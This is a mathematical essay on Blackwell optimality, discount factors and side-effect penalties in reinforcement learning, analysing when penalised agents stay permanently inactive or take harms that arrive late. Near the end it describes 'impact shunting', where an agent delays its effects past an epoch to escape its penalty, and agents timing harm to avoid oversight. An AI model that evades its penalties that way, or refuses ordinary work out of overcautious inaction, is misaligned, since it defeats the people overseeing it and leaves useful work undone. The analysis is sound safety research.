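The higher criteria correspond to further terms in the expansion. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, write the return as a series in the interest rate (1−γ)/γ. The coefficients are the gain, the bias and one number for each higher order. They restate Veinott's result that n-discount optimality ranks policies by the first coefficient, breaking ties by the second, and so on up to order n.

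A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Blackwell optimality is the most selective of these criteria because it rules out every policy that any of Veinott's criteria would rule out. Veinott showed that a policy that is n-discount optimal, with n equal to the number of states, is already Blackwell optimal, so only finitely many of his criteria need to be checked.

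This strict order can be what a designer wants. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models that reason before they answer, seeking the shortest reasoning among the policies with the highest success rate. If the model earns a single reward for a correct answer, every policy has gain 0, the success rate is the undiscounted total, and length matters only at the next order, so the model cannot trade accuracy for brevity. A running safety penalty creates the same kind of order, but it ranks policies by the penalty first, and the task's entire value matters only when penalties are equal.

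Overtaking optimality does without discounting altogether. It compares running totals after T steps. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against any other policy, the amount by which its total falls behind shrinks to nothing as T grows:

lim inf of [total of π\* after T steps − total of π after T steps] is at least 0

In the one-task example the totals are 10 − 0.1T and 0, so inaction is ahead from step 101 onwards and stays ahead.

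The overtaking criterion can fail to rank policies that Blackwell optimality ranks. Suppose a policy earns 1, −2, +2, −2, +2, … forever. Its running totals are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which alternate above and below inaction's total of 0, so neither policy overtakes the other. Both also have a gain of 0 and a bias of 0. However, the policy's discounted return is (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is positive at every γ below 1, so it beats inaction under Blackwell's criterion.

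### Why no finite reward is large enough

The expansion leads to a general result for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The result requires three assumptions about policies that begin in the starting state.

- The inaction policy earns nothing and incurs no penalty, so its return is 0 at every γ.
- A policy that never does the task earns no reward, so its return is at most 0.
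- Every stationary policy that does the task, or does it with some probability, has a negative gain.

Then the inaction policy is Blackwell optimal from that state.

The proof starts from the return of any deterministic stationary policy that does the task, which is g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ) with g below 0. As γ approaches 1, the first term falls towards minus infinity while b stays fixed and e(γ) vanishes, so each such policy has a threshold below 1 beyond which its return is always negative. A finite process has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the largest of these thresholds, γ\*, is also below 1. For every γ between γ\* and 1, each policy that does the task returns less than 0, and each policy that avoids it returns at most 0. In a finite process some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal for a given γ, so no more complicated policy can do better. Inaction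 returns 0 and is therefore optimal throughout the interval, which is what Blackwell optimality means.

The assumptions do not involve λ or the size of the reward R. When the reward comes only once, the gain of a task policy is −λ times the long-run average of d, which is negative for every positive λ if the change lasts. R affects only the bias b.

A single exception breaks the third assumption. If the agent can do the task and then restore the baseline, that policy has gain 0 and bias 9.9, so it beats inaction on the tie-break. The same holds if the change fades by itself. Inaction is guaranteed only when every available way of doing the task leaves something that the measure keeps penalising.

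The proof also works only if the number of policies is finite. Suppose the agent can choose among infinitely many versions of the task, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, …. Each earns a reward of 10, and version k leaves a change that incurs a penalty of 1/k per step. All of them have negative gain. But version k returns 10 − 1/(k(1−γ)), which is positive once k exceeds 1/(10(1−γ)). For any discount factor γ, some version is therefore worth doing, so inaction is not optimal. The result could fail in this way for an agent with ever gentler methods, but only if it had infinitely many of them.

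### The four pairings of reward and penalty

The table applies the criteria to the four combinations of one-off and recurring rewards and penalties. Inaction has a gain, bias and total of 0 in all four.

| Reward | Penalty | Gain from acting | Bias from acting | Undiscounted total | Average criterion | Bias, Blackwell and overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 once | 50 once | 0 | −40 | −40 | Tie | No-op |
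| 10 once | 0.1 per step | −0.1 | +10 | −∞ | No-op | No-op |
| 0.2 per step | 50 once | +0.2 | −50 | +∞ | Act | Act |
| 0.2 per step | 0.1 per step | +0.1 | 0 | +∞ | Act | Act |

In the first row, an agent that maximises its average reward is indifferent between doing nothing and causing a serious accident for a reward of 10, even if the penalty for the accident were 50 million. It is also indifferent between doing nothing and completing a useful one-off task with no side effects. A limit on average cost would not rule out the accident either. The bias criterion correctly ranks doing nothing above the accident, because both gains are 0 and the accident's bias of −40 then decides the comparison.

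In the third row the bias is −50, but it does not affect the choice under any criterion in the table because acting has the higher gain. The agent therefore accepts the accident, as a sufficiently far-sighted discounting agent does. Refining the average criterion with biases and higher-order terms protects against a one-off harm only when the options have the same long-run average reward.

This bears on a common argument for Blackwell optimality. Grand-Clément and colleagues observe that doctors care about a patient's condition throughout treatment as well as about survival, and that the average return ignores anything temporary. They recommend Blackwell optimality as "balancing long-term and short-term goals". But the balance heavily favours the long term, because the patient's condition during treatment affects the choice only between treatments whose long-run averages are exactly equal.

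### The Blackwell discount factor

For any actual agent, it matters how close to 1 the discount factor must be to count as "sufficiently close". Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. It is the 0.99 threshold in the one-task example and 0.996 for the accident in the third row of the table. In the first and fourth rows it is 0, because the same choice is best at every horizon.

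They distinguish the Blackwell discount factor from the point after which one particular Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. Earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's survey, had tended to confuse the two. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions. The first returns 1 at every γ, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second action is better than the first between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. From 1/2 onwards the first action is optimal, and it is the only Blackwell optimal choice. But at γ = 3/4 the third action also returns exactly 1, so a program that solved the problem there might choose it even though it is not Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

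The best policy can also change more than once as γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. A penalty can cause such reversals too. Suppose a task brings a reward of 10, then a penalty of 1 at each of the next 20 steps while repairs go on, and then a reward of 0.02 per step for ever. Its return is about +2.1 at γ = 0.9, −6.4 at γ = 0.99 and +9.8 at γ = 0.999. A designer who tested only the first two values would wrongly conclude that inaction is best as γ approaches 1.

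The proof that the Blackwell discount factor exists is algebraic. For a fixed policy, the discounted return solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it has finitely many zeros unless it is 0 everywhere. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there are finitely many of these zeros in total, so above some γ less than 1 no two policies change order in any state.

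Grand-Clément and Petrik go on to bound how close to 1 this last zero can lie. They assume that all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m, and they use a theorem on how close together two roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be. Their bound is 1 − η, with

η = 1 / [2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N], N = 2S − 1, L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S

where S is the number of states and r/m is the largest absolute reward. It needs no assumption about which states the agent can reach from which others. It also yields a method for finding Blackwell optimal policies: solve the ordinary discounted problem at γ = 1 − η. They show that this takes polynomial time.

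The bound is extremely conservative. In the one-task example, S is 2, m is 10 and r is 99, so η is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. The guarantee therefore starts at an effective horizon of more than 10²⁵ steps, although the switch actually happens at 100 steps.

Allamigeon and colleagues have since tightened this a great deal. They found that one needs to compare only policies that differ in a single state, and this leads to much smaller polynomials. Their lower bound on the interest rate at the threshold is

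1 / [4 · W · M^(S−1) · C]

where W is the largest absolute reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and C is the largest binomial coefficient in row S + 1 of Pascal's triangle. In the one-task example W is 99, M is 1 and C is 3. The interest rate is then at least 1/1,188, so the Blackwell discount factor is at most about 0.9992. This corresponds to an effective horizon of 1,189 steps.

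They also construct cases in which the threshold really is extremely close to 1. The paper minimises costs, but treating its numbers as rewards to maximise gives the same threshold. In one case, which resembles a risky job, the agent can stay where it is for 0, or take a reward that carries a small chance of starting down a chain of states. At each state in the chain it either moves on, with probability 1/M, or returns to the start. At the end it loses 1 per step for ever. With a reward of 1, seven states and M = 10, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the end. An agent with an effective horizon below about a million steps keeps taking the reward, and one with a longer horizon stays where it is. Each extra state makes that cutoff ten times longer.

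All these bounds depend on a limit to how precisely the rewards and probabilities are specified, and Allamigeon and colleagues note that no bound is possible without one. The one-task example shows why, since its threshold of 1 − λ/10 gets arbitrarily close to 1 as λ approaches 0.

Most of this research aims to compute Blackwell optimal policies, so it looks for a γ safely above the Blackwell discount factor. With a running penalty on a harmless change, the Blackwell optimal policy is inaction, so the designer needs to keep γ below that factor. An upper bound on the factor doesn't help, because it gives a horizon at which inaction is certain, and the agent may stop working at a much shorter one.

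Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when γ is extremely close to 1, a computer of limited precision mostly picks up the gain and the bias, and may miss the finer differences that single out a Blackwell optimal policy. They therefore advise a γ above the Blackwell discount factor but below some practical ceiling. An agent that faces a running penalty would still find inaction optimal despite these errors, because the difference that makes inaction optimal is in the gain, the largest term.

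### Uncertain models and aversion to risk

Blackwell proved that an optimal policy of this kind always exists for finite processes with known probabilities and an agent that maximises expected return. Researchers have since tested what happens without these conditions.

Grand-Clément and colleagues study agents that know only a set of possible transition probabilities and plan for the worst case in it. Even when the worst case can be chosen separately for each action in each state, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. In their counterexample, the agent has two actions whose probability sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often. As γ approaches 1, the action with the higher worst-case return keeps changing, so neither stays optimal.

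They also prove a weaker guarantee that always holds. Some stationary policy comes within any chosen margin ε of the best worst-case return per step, for all γ close enough to 1. "Per step" means that returns are multiplied by 1−γ before they are compared. A one-off accident with a penalty of 50 then counts for only 50(1−γ), which falls below any margin as γ approaches 1. The policies with this property are exactly the average-optimal ones, so the weaker guarantee, like average optimality, gives no weight to one-off harm in the limit. Blackwell optimal policies themselves exist if the set of probabilities is "definable", which roughly means that well-behaved functions describe it. This covers virtually all the sets that people use in practice when uncertainty is separate for each action.

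If the worst case has to be chosen jointly for all actions in a state, there may not even be an average-optimal policy. In one example, the agent can guarantee an average reward of 1 − ε, for any ε above 0, by taking a certain action with probability ε at each step. No policy guarantees 1, because never taking the action gives 0 in the worst case. In another example, adapted from the Big Match, the best stationary policy for any discount factor has a worst-case average of 0, while a policy that randomises equally between two actions at the first step and then sticks to one of them guarantees 1/2. Planning with a discount factor near 1 can therefore lead to a poor worst-case average.

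In a simpler example of theirs, an agent leaves a neutral state with probability α at each step. When it leaves, it enters a state with a penalty of 1 per step for ever with probability up to 1−α, and otherwise a state with no penalty. For any α above 0 the agent eventually leaves, so its worst-case gain is −(1−α). At α = 0 it never leaves and the gain is 0. A one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step therefore gives a gain of almost −1, but a discounted loss of only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Under the average criterion, a tiny but repeated risk of a permanent penalty counts almost as much as the certainty of one.

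Although Blackwell optimal policies may not exist, a running penalty can still make inaction Blackwell optimal. Suppose uncertainty is separate for each action and inaction returns 0 under every possible model. If each policy that does the task has a negative gain under at least one model, its worst-case return falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, and inaction is Blackwell optimal.

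Uncertainty about how long a change lasts can make an agent do nothing when it would otherwise act. If the change in the one-task example fades with a known probability of 5 per cent per step, the expected total penalty never exceeds 2 and the agent does the task at every γ. If the designer knows only that this probability lies between 0 and 5 per cent, the worst case is a permanent change, and an agent that plans for it does nothing once γ is above 0.99.

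The original theorem does not generally carry over to risk-sensitive agents, which maximise (1/θ) ln E[exp(θG)] instead of the expected return E[G]. A negative θ gives bad outcomes more weight. In *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024) found that the best discounted policy for such an agent typically changes over time. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and the agent is closer to risk-neutral about small amounts than about large ones, so its rule for step 100 may differ from its rule for step 0. In general, then, no single stationary policy can be optimal for all γ near 1.

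Bäuerle and colleagues recover a weaker property under assumptions that keep the process mixing among its states. For each step n, if the discount factor is above some threshold below 1, the rule that the best discounted policy uses at step n is optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average when the agent applies it at every step. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, illustrate this with an example that has three states and two rules. The best discounted policy follows one rule for a while and then switches permanently to the other. As the discount factor approaches 1, the switch either moves to the first step or happens later and later without limit, depending on which rule has the better long-run average. They add that such existence results depend on having finitely many states, and that there are known counterexamples in processes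 with infinitely many states and no further mixing assumptions.

Risk aversion makes no difference in the one-task example because nothing in it is random. The risk-sensitive return equals the ordinary return for every θ, so the switch to inaction still comes at 0.99.

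## Does making the agent short-sighted solve the problem?

In the one-task example, any γ below 0.99 makes the harmless task worth doing, so a designer could prevent permanent inaction by making the agent short-sighted. But a short-sighted agent also gives little weight to real harm that occurs far in the future.

### Harm that arrives late

Suppose the agent also has the chance to take a harmful action that pays 10 at once and costs 1,000 after τ steps, such as storing a corrosive chemical in a tank that will eventually leak. The return from this action is

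10 − 1,000γ^τ

The agent refuses if this is negative, which requires γ to be above (10/1,000)^(1/τ).

| Delay τ | Refuses the harmful action if γ is above | Does the harmless task if γ is below | Can one γ do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.912 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.977 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.99 | No |

With a delay of 50 steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 behaves well because the harmless task returns +8 and the harmful action returns −67. At γ = 0.9, the harmful action returns +4.8, so the agent takes it.

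The two limits on γ meet when 0.99^τ = 0.01, which gives τ = ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), or about 458 steps. If the harm takes longer than that to arrive, no single γ makes the agent both do the harmless task and refuse the harmful action. The maximum delay is the same if the agent has to choose between the two, because at γ = 0.99 the running penalty for the harmless task adds up to exactly 10.

Making the harm worse extends the longest delay that a single γ can handle, but only logarithmically. That limit is roughly (R/c) · ln(H/R), where R is the reward, c the running penalty and H the size of the harm. Making the harm a thousand times larger, to H = 1,000,000, raises the limit only from 458 steps to about 1,145.

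Lowering λ helps more, but only up to a point. If the 1,000 lost by taking the harmful action is a penalty, equal to λ = 0.1 times a measured harm of 10,000, lowering λ to 0.01 reduces that penalty to 100 and raises the limit to about 2,300 steps. The limit peaks at about 3,680 steps when λ is near 0.0027. It falls to zero at λ = 0.001, because the penalty for the harmful action no longer exceeds its reward.

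### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some safety researchers want short horizons for a different reason. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon among its possible safeguards. For example, developers could train an agent to write tests and code in separate stages, so that it gains nothing by writing tests that its own code will easily pass. The report warns that a naive version might produce agents that can't plan for the long term.

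This safeguard removes the incentive for plans whose rewards come late. But the harmful action above brings its reward early and its downside late, so a shorter horizon makes it more attractive.

A strict cut-off works in even fewer cases than discounting. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead, so it never invests in new capabilities that pay off later than that. Suppose such an agent must take each opportunity at once or lose it. It does the harmless task only if 0.1N is less than 10, so N must be below 100. It refuses the harmful action only if the harm arrives within N steps. If the harm is delayed by 99 steps or more, no value of N makes the agent both do the harmless task and refuse the harmful action. A larger harm does not change this, because the agent gives no weight to anything more than N steps ahead.

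*MONA* (2025) combines a short optimisation horizon with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. An overseer who foresaw the leak could subtract the 1,000 immediately, so that the agent would refuse at every γ, and could leave the harmless change unpenalised. This would solve both problems in the example, but only if the overseer can predict the harm and distinguish it from harmless change.

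*MONA* treats the choice of horizon as a trade-off between safety and performance, and offers no guarantee that shortening it prevents misbehaviour. An agent that looks M steps ahead may start a longer scheme by accident, because the first steps happen to earn a high reward, and then be able to complete it in fewer than M steps. A longer horizon does not always improve performance either, since a very short-sighted agent may by luck do better in the long run than one that looks somewhat further ahead.

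### Separate discount factors for reward and harm

A designer could instead discount harm more slowly than reward. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* keeps separate estimates of future reward and future norm violations. For tasks that end, the paper advises a discount factor of 1 for violations, so that distant but inevitable ones keep their full weight. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) also uses a discount factor of 1 to find states from which a patient's death is unavoidable. Without discounting, one of its estimates is exactly −1 in every such state, however far off death is.

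This works for counting events that happen once. But if the agent also discounts the running penalty in the one-task example more slowly, the agent again prefers inaction. With a discount factor of 0.999, that penalty adds up to 100, whatever discount factor applies to the reward.

Using two discount factors can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses at each step between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Valued from today, play is better today (0.5 against 0.3), but work is better tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25). The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, for a total of 3.20. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing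 for ever. This is worth only 1.00, the least of the four plans that Pitis compares.

A similar conflict arises with penalties. Take the earlier stream of tasks, with one new task at every step, and suppose that the agent discounts rewards at 0.9 and penalties at 0.98. Whenever a task arrives, the agent weighs a reward of 10 against a total penalty of 5, so it does the task. Seen from step 0, however, a task at step t is worth

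10 · 0.9^t − 5 · 0.98^t

which is negative from step 9 onwards. An agent that keeps to its original evaluation does nine tasks and then nothing for ever, because the penalties lose weight more slowly than the rewards.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. The theorem assumes that each objective and the combined preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and are consistent over time. It also assumes that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Together, these conditions force all the objectives to share one discount factor. If their discount factors differ, a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot combine them. An agent can still combine them consistently by keeping a record of the past, which takes one extra parameter per objective. In the stream of tasks, this is the agent that stops after nine.

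### Keeping γ low and raising the penalty for failure

The limit of 458 steps assumes that the penalty for the harm is fixed. A designer who can specify in advance what counts as failure can keep γ low and penalise failure more heavily. At γ = 0.98, the harmless task returns +5. To make the agent refuse a harmful action that gives a reward of 10 now, the penalty must exceed 10/0.98^τ, which is about 27 if failure comes after 50 steps and about 5.9 billion if it comes after 1,000.

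*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies when a penalty of this sort is enough. The designer specifies a set of failure states, such as a robot lying broken on the floor. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a shelf hasn't failed yet, but it has left the kernel, because nothing it does can prevent the crash. A controller is safe if it never takes the agent from a state in the kernel to failure.

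They assume that the system is deterministic and that failure follows within some maximum time T after the agent leaves the kernel. They prove that any failure penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal controller safe. Those controllers also earn as much task reward as any safe controller can.

To state how large the penalty has to be, write γ as e^(−1/h), where h is the agent's time scale, close to the effective horizon when γ is near 1. In continuous time, a penalty is sufficient if it is above

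(R · h − V) · e^(T/h) − R · h

Here R is the highest reward rate outside the kernel, and V is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe controller. The agent gives a failure at time T only e^(−T/h) of its full weight, so the designer must multiply the penalty by the exponential factor to offset this discounting.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, up to 5 units away, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. If h is 1, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time, 295 for 5 units and 43,900 for 10.

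A very short-sighted robot needs a huge penalty even for a short fall. For a fall of 1 unit, the minimum penalty is about 4,400 at h = 0.1 and 4.3 at h = 2. As h increases further, the minimum rises slowly towards 6, because a more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the losses it takes while crossing the shelf. Making an agent more far-sighted can also increase the penalty it needs, if staying safe means a long run of negative rewards.

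The task reward also affects how large the penalty must be. In a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty is enough if the only reward is for reaching the desired orbit. If the reward is for being near that orbit at any speed, the minimum penalty rises to 111, because a satellite can earn reward on its way to a crash. With negative rewards for high speed and thruster use, the minimum is 136.

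One practical remedy is to apply the penalty earlier. If one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first. In the leaking-tank example, a penalty above 10 for storing the chemical would work at any γ. This requires the designer to know which actions lead to the leak.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar condition for an agent that loses C at every step after a failure. If failure comes at most H steps after the point of no return, the agent never chooses it when

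C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards. If these are 1 and 0 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and about 23,000 for H = 1,000. They argue that short horizons are often enough in practice, since a driver needs to look ahead only as far as the car's stopping distance. Their algorithm looked 10 steps ahead on simulated walking and running robots, and it earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than several other methods. For slow harm, such as a leak that takes years, this assumption fails.

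Dropping discounting removes the exponential factor, but the penalty still depends on the environment. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. It derives a penalty proportional to D/C, where D is the longest expected time to an end state and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and D is 100, the penalty is 220 at C = 0.5 and 11,000 at C = 0.01. Any larger penalty also minimises the chance of an unsafe ending but slows learning. Permanent inaction is never optimal here, because *ROSARL* assumes that a policy that might never reach an end state can accumulate unlimited losses.

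### When the agent deliberately keeps some randomness

Many learning algorithms use entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choice of actions random and so helps it explore. A number called the temperature sets the size of this reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the result about failure penalties to such agents.

The extension is weaker, because an entropy-regularised agent gives every action some probability, including actions that lead to failure. No finite penalty reduces that probability to zero, but a large enough one brings it below any chosen level and brings the agent's behaviour as close as desired to that of the best agent that never fails. If the deployed agent then takes only the most likely action in each state, a finite penalty is enough for complete safety.

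The penalty must still grow exponentially with the longest path from the point of no return to failure. It must also rise with the temperature, because a large enough reward for randomness outweighs any fixed penalty. A high temperature also makes the agent avoid states in which many actions are unsafe. In tests on a simulated pendulum, agents earned more reward the further they leaned towards a target angle, but those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. On a one-legged hopping robot with a failure penalty of 500, some agents trained at higher temperatures learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. The penalty contributed to this inaction even though the agents could have avoided it while hopping, because the reward for randomness also favoured states with many safe actions.

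### Avoidable and unavoidable penalties

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* seems to contradict the one-task example. It implies that a larger penalty never makes the agent worse at its task, but in the example a large enough λ makes the agent stop working altogether.

A failure penalty differs from a side-effect penalty in that the agent can do useful work without incurring it. Massiani and colleagues penalise only failure. Inside the viability kernel the agent can work forever without failing, so the best safe policy never incurs the penalty and its return doesn't depend on the penalty's size. In the one-task example, the return from cooking safely would be the same whether the penalty for setting the kitchen on fire were 50 or 50 million. A side-effect penalty applies to the task itself and to nearly every other useful action, so a larger λ lowers the return from working.

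Their theorem that a large penalty leads to the best safe policy still applies if the designer treats every lasting change as a failure. The viability kernel is then just the untouched state, so the only safe policy is to choose the no-op for ever.

A recurring penalty can still be avoidable. Thomas and colleagues penalise the agent at every step after a failure, but this doesn't make their agents do nothing, because the agents can avoid the penalty by working without failing.

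When accidents are random, a large enough one-off penalty can favour inaction however short-sighted the agent is. Suppose the task in the example leaves no lasting change but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an immediate accident with a one-off penalty p, while doing nothing is safe. The return from acting is 10 − p/1,000, so any penalty above 10,000 makes inaction the best policy at every γ. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to random systems in which the agent can still avoid failure with certainty. Where it cannot, they expect penalties to make the agent worse at its task.

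They also show that a penalty cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk. In their example, an agent can take a risky action with any probability, and the best policy within the designer's risk limit is to take it 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it may choose any probability, including one that exceeds the limit.

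Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, make a similar distinction for agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest cost. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. If some policy avoids all dead ends, the penalty for reaching one can be infinite and the problem still has a sensible solution. If every policy risks a dead end, an infinite penalty makes every policy infinitely bad, so the policies can't be ranked.

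For unavoidable dead ends with a finite penalty, Kolobov and colleagues let the agent accept the penalty and give up whenever reaching the goal would cost at least as much. They compare this to someone who has a ticket for a concert in another city and would rather lose the price of the ticket than hire a business jet. For risks such as death on Mount Everest, where people may regard the loss as infinite, they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve this maximum. Under this rule, the agent would not stay at base camp if it had any chance of reaching the summit, because staying gives it none. Most side-effect penalties do not rule out inaction in this way, since doing nothing incurs no penalty even when the task remains undone.

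### Dividing time into epochs

Another way to limit the horizon is to divide time into long epochs and restart the penalties in each one. Turner's 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, does this in an early version of attainable utility preservation. The agent's task utility for a whole course of events lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty again depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

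The designer sets the scale by measuring the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The agent's allowance is N times that penalty. The agent divides each penalty by the allowance before subtracting the result from its utility, so a plan that exceeds the allowance loses more than 1. Since the task can never be worth more than 1, doing nothing is better than any such plan.

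*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives an example in which the agent gets a utility of 1 for knocking over a paint bucket and covering a square with paint. The penalty is an average over four goals: painting the square, leaving it unpainted, entering a closet and staying out of it. Knocking over the bucket makes one of the four unattainable, so the penalty is 0.25. With N = 1 and a reference penalty of 0.5, this uses half the allowance, and the agent knocks over the bucket for a net utility of 0.5. If the reference penalty were 0.2, the same action would use 1.25 times the allowance and have a net utility of −0.25, so the agent would do nothing.

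The agent's past penalties count against new plans until the epoch ends. Without this rule, an agent could keep restarting a plan that seemed to fit within its allowance each time, without counting the impact it had already had. Resetting the past penalties to zero at the end of the epoch stops the agent from becoming permanently inactive once it has used up its allowance, but it also allows the total impact to grow with the number of epochs. Turner suggests an epoch of about 100 years. If a designer used one-day epochs with the same allowance, the agent could use about 36,500 allowances over those 100 years.

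The same trade-off appears if we add epochs to the running penalty in the one-task example. Suppose each epoch lasts 50 steps, and the baseline resets to the current state of the world when a new epoch starts. The total penalty for the harmless task is then at most 5, so the agent does the task at any γ. But harm that arrives 50 or more steps after the action that caused it always falls in a later epoch, so the agent isn't penalised for it.

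With longer epochs, the penalty covers more delayed harm, but not all of it. In an epoch of 10,000 steps, harm that takes 1,000 steps to arrive escapes the penalty if the agent causes it during the last 1,000 steps. An agent that can take the harmful action at any time can wait until then.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that the penalty captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, and it leaves open how far agents would wait to take advantage of this. It also describes "impact shunting", in which an agent uses some mechanism to delay the effects of its actions until after the epoch. One proposed safeguard is to reject actions that do not bring the agent closer to its goal within the epoch, since setting up such a delay may not help with the task. Another is for operators to commit in advance to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long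 time and then resumes work.

Shutting the agent down at the end of every epoch would not help. If the agent is certain that it will be off by then whatever it does, the long-term penalty for the reference action is zero, so it cannot be used to scale the other penalties. A fail-safe rule then gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than any task can be worth, so the agent does nothing. A planning horizon that moves forward at each step would remove the fixed deadline, but Turner suspects it would make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

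## Can an agent postpone a worthwhile action for ever?

In most of the cases so far, an agent did nothing because acting scored worse than inaction. An agent can also postpone an action for ever even though it rates acting above never acting. This happens if, at every step, it rates acting later at least as highly as acting now.

To study delay by itself, suppose the change in the one-task example fades after one step and the task stays available until the agent does it. Doing the task then earns a reward of 10 and a single penalty of 0.1, for a net value of 9.9. An agent that discounts does the task at once, because delay reduces the value of a positive return. Without discounting, the agent doesn't have this reason to act early.

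### Now, later or never

| Measure | Act now | Act at step 50 | Never act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of them |
| Bias | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 | Now or at step 50 |
| Running total after step 50 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 | Now or at step 50 |

Under the average criterion, which ignores one-off rewards, the agent can put the task off for ever. The bias and overtaking criteria rule out never acting but allow any finite delay. Of the criteria considered so far, only 1-discount optimality favours acting now, because it magnifies differences in timing. Acting now rather than at step 50 raises the discounted return by 9.9(1−γ⁵⁰). Dividing this by 1−γ gives 9.9(1 + γ + … + γ⁴⁹), which approaches 495 as γ approaches 1, or 9.9 for each step of delay. Acting now is also Blackwell optimal.

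An agent can delay a task without keeping track of time. If it does the task with probability q at each step, the average delay is (1−q)/q steps. When q is one in a million, the average delay is 999,999 steps and the bias is still 9.9.

The same tie can mislead an agent that chooses actions by comparing estimated values. Let V be the undiscounted value of the untouched state. Acting is worth 9.9, and waiting brings nothing now and leaves the agent where it was, so the optimality equation is

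V = max(9.9, V)

Suppose an agent can either act now, which is worth 9.9, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. Without discounting, the value V of its position satisfies V = max(9.9, V). V = 9.9 is a solution, and it makes acting and waiting look equally good. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting collects nothing, while its estimate stays at 9.9. An overestimate such as V = 20 also solves the equation, and it makes waiting look strictly better at every step. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the equation becomes V = max(9.9, γV). Its only solution is V = 9.9, so waiting is worth 9.9γ, which is less than the value of acting.

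### Payoffs that grow while the agent waits

If the payoff rises with waiting, there may be no best time to act. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first acts in cycle k. An agent with a lifespan of m cycles should wait until the last one. As m grows, the best time to act gets later, and in the limit the agent never acts. It then receives 0, although it could have earned a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

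Discounting makes this agent act eventually. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k+1 increases the discounted reward only if k² is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the agent acts after roughly the square root of that horizon, around cycle 10 at γ = 0.99 and cycle 100 at γ = 0.9999. Because this waiting time grows without bound as γ approaches 1, no policy is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell's existence theorem doesn't apply because the payoff depends on how long the agent has waited, which gives the process infinitely many states.

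Discounting doesn't prevent endless postponement if the payoff grows fast enough. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that believes in an infinite horizon maintains the reservoir for ever without using it. With a discount factor of γ, each step of waiting multiplies the reservoir's discounted value by 2γ, so waiting still looks better at any γ above 1/2.

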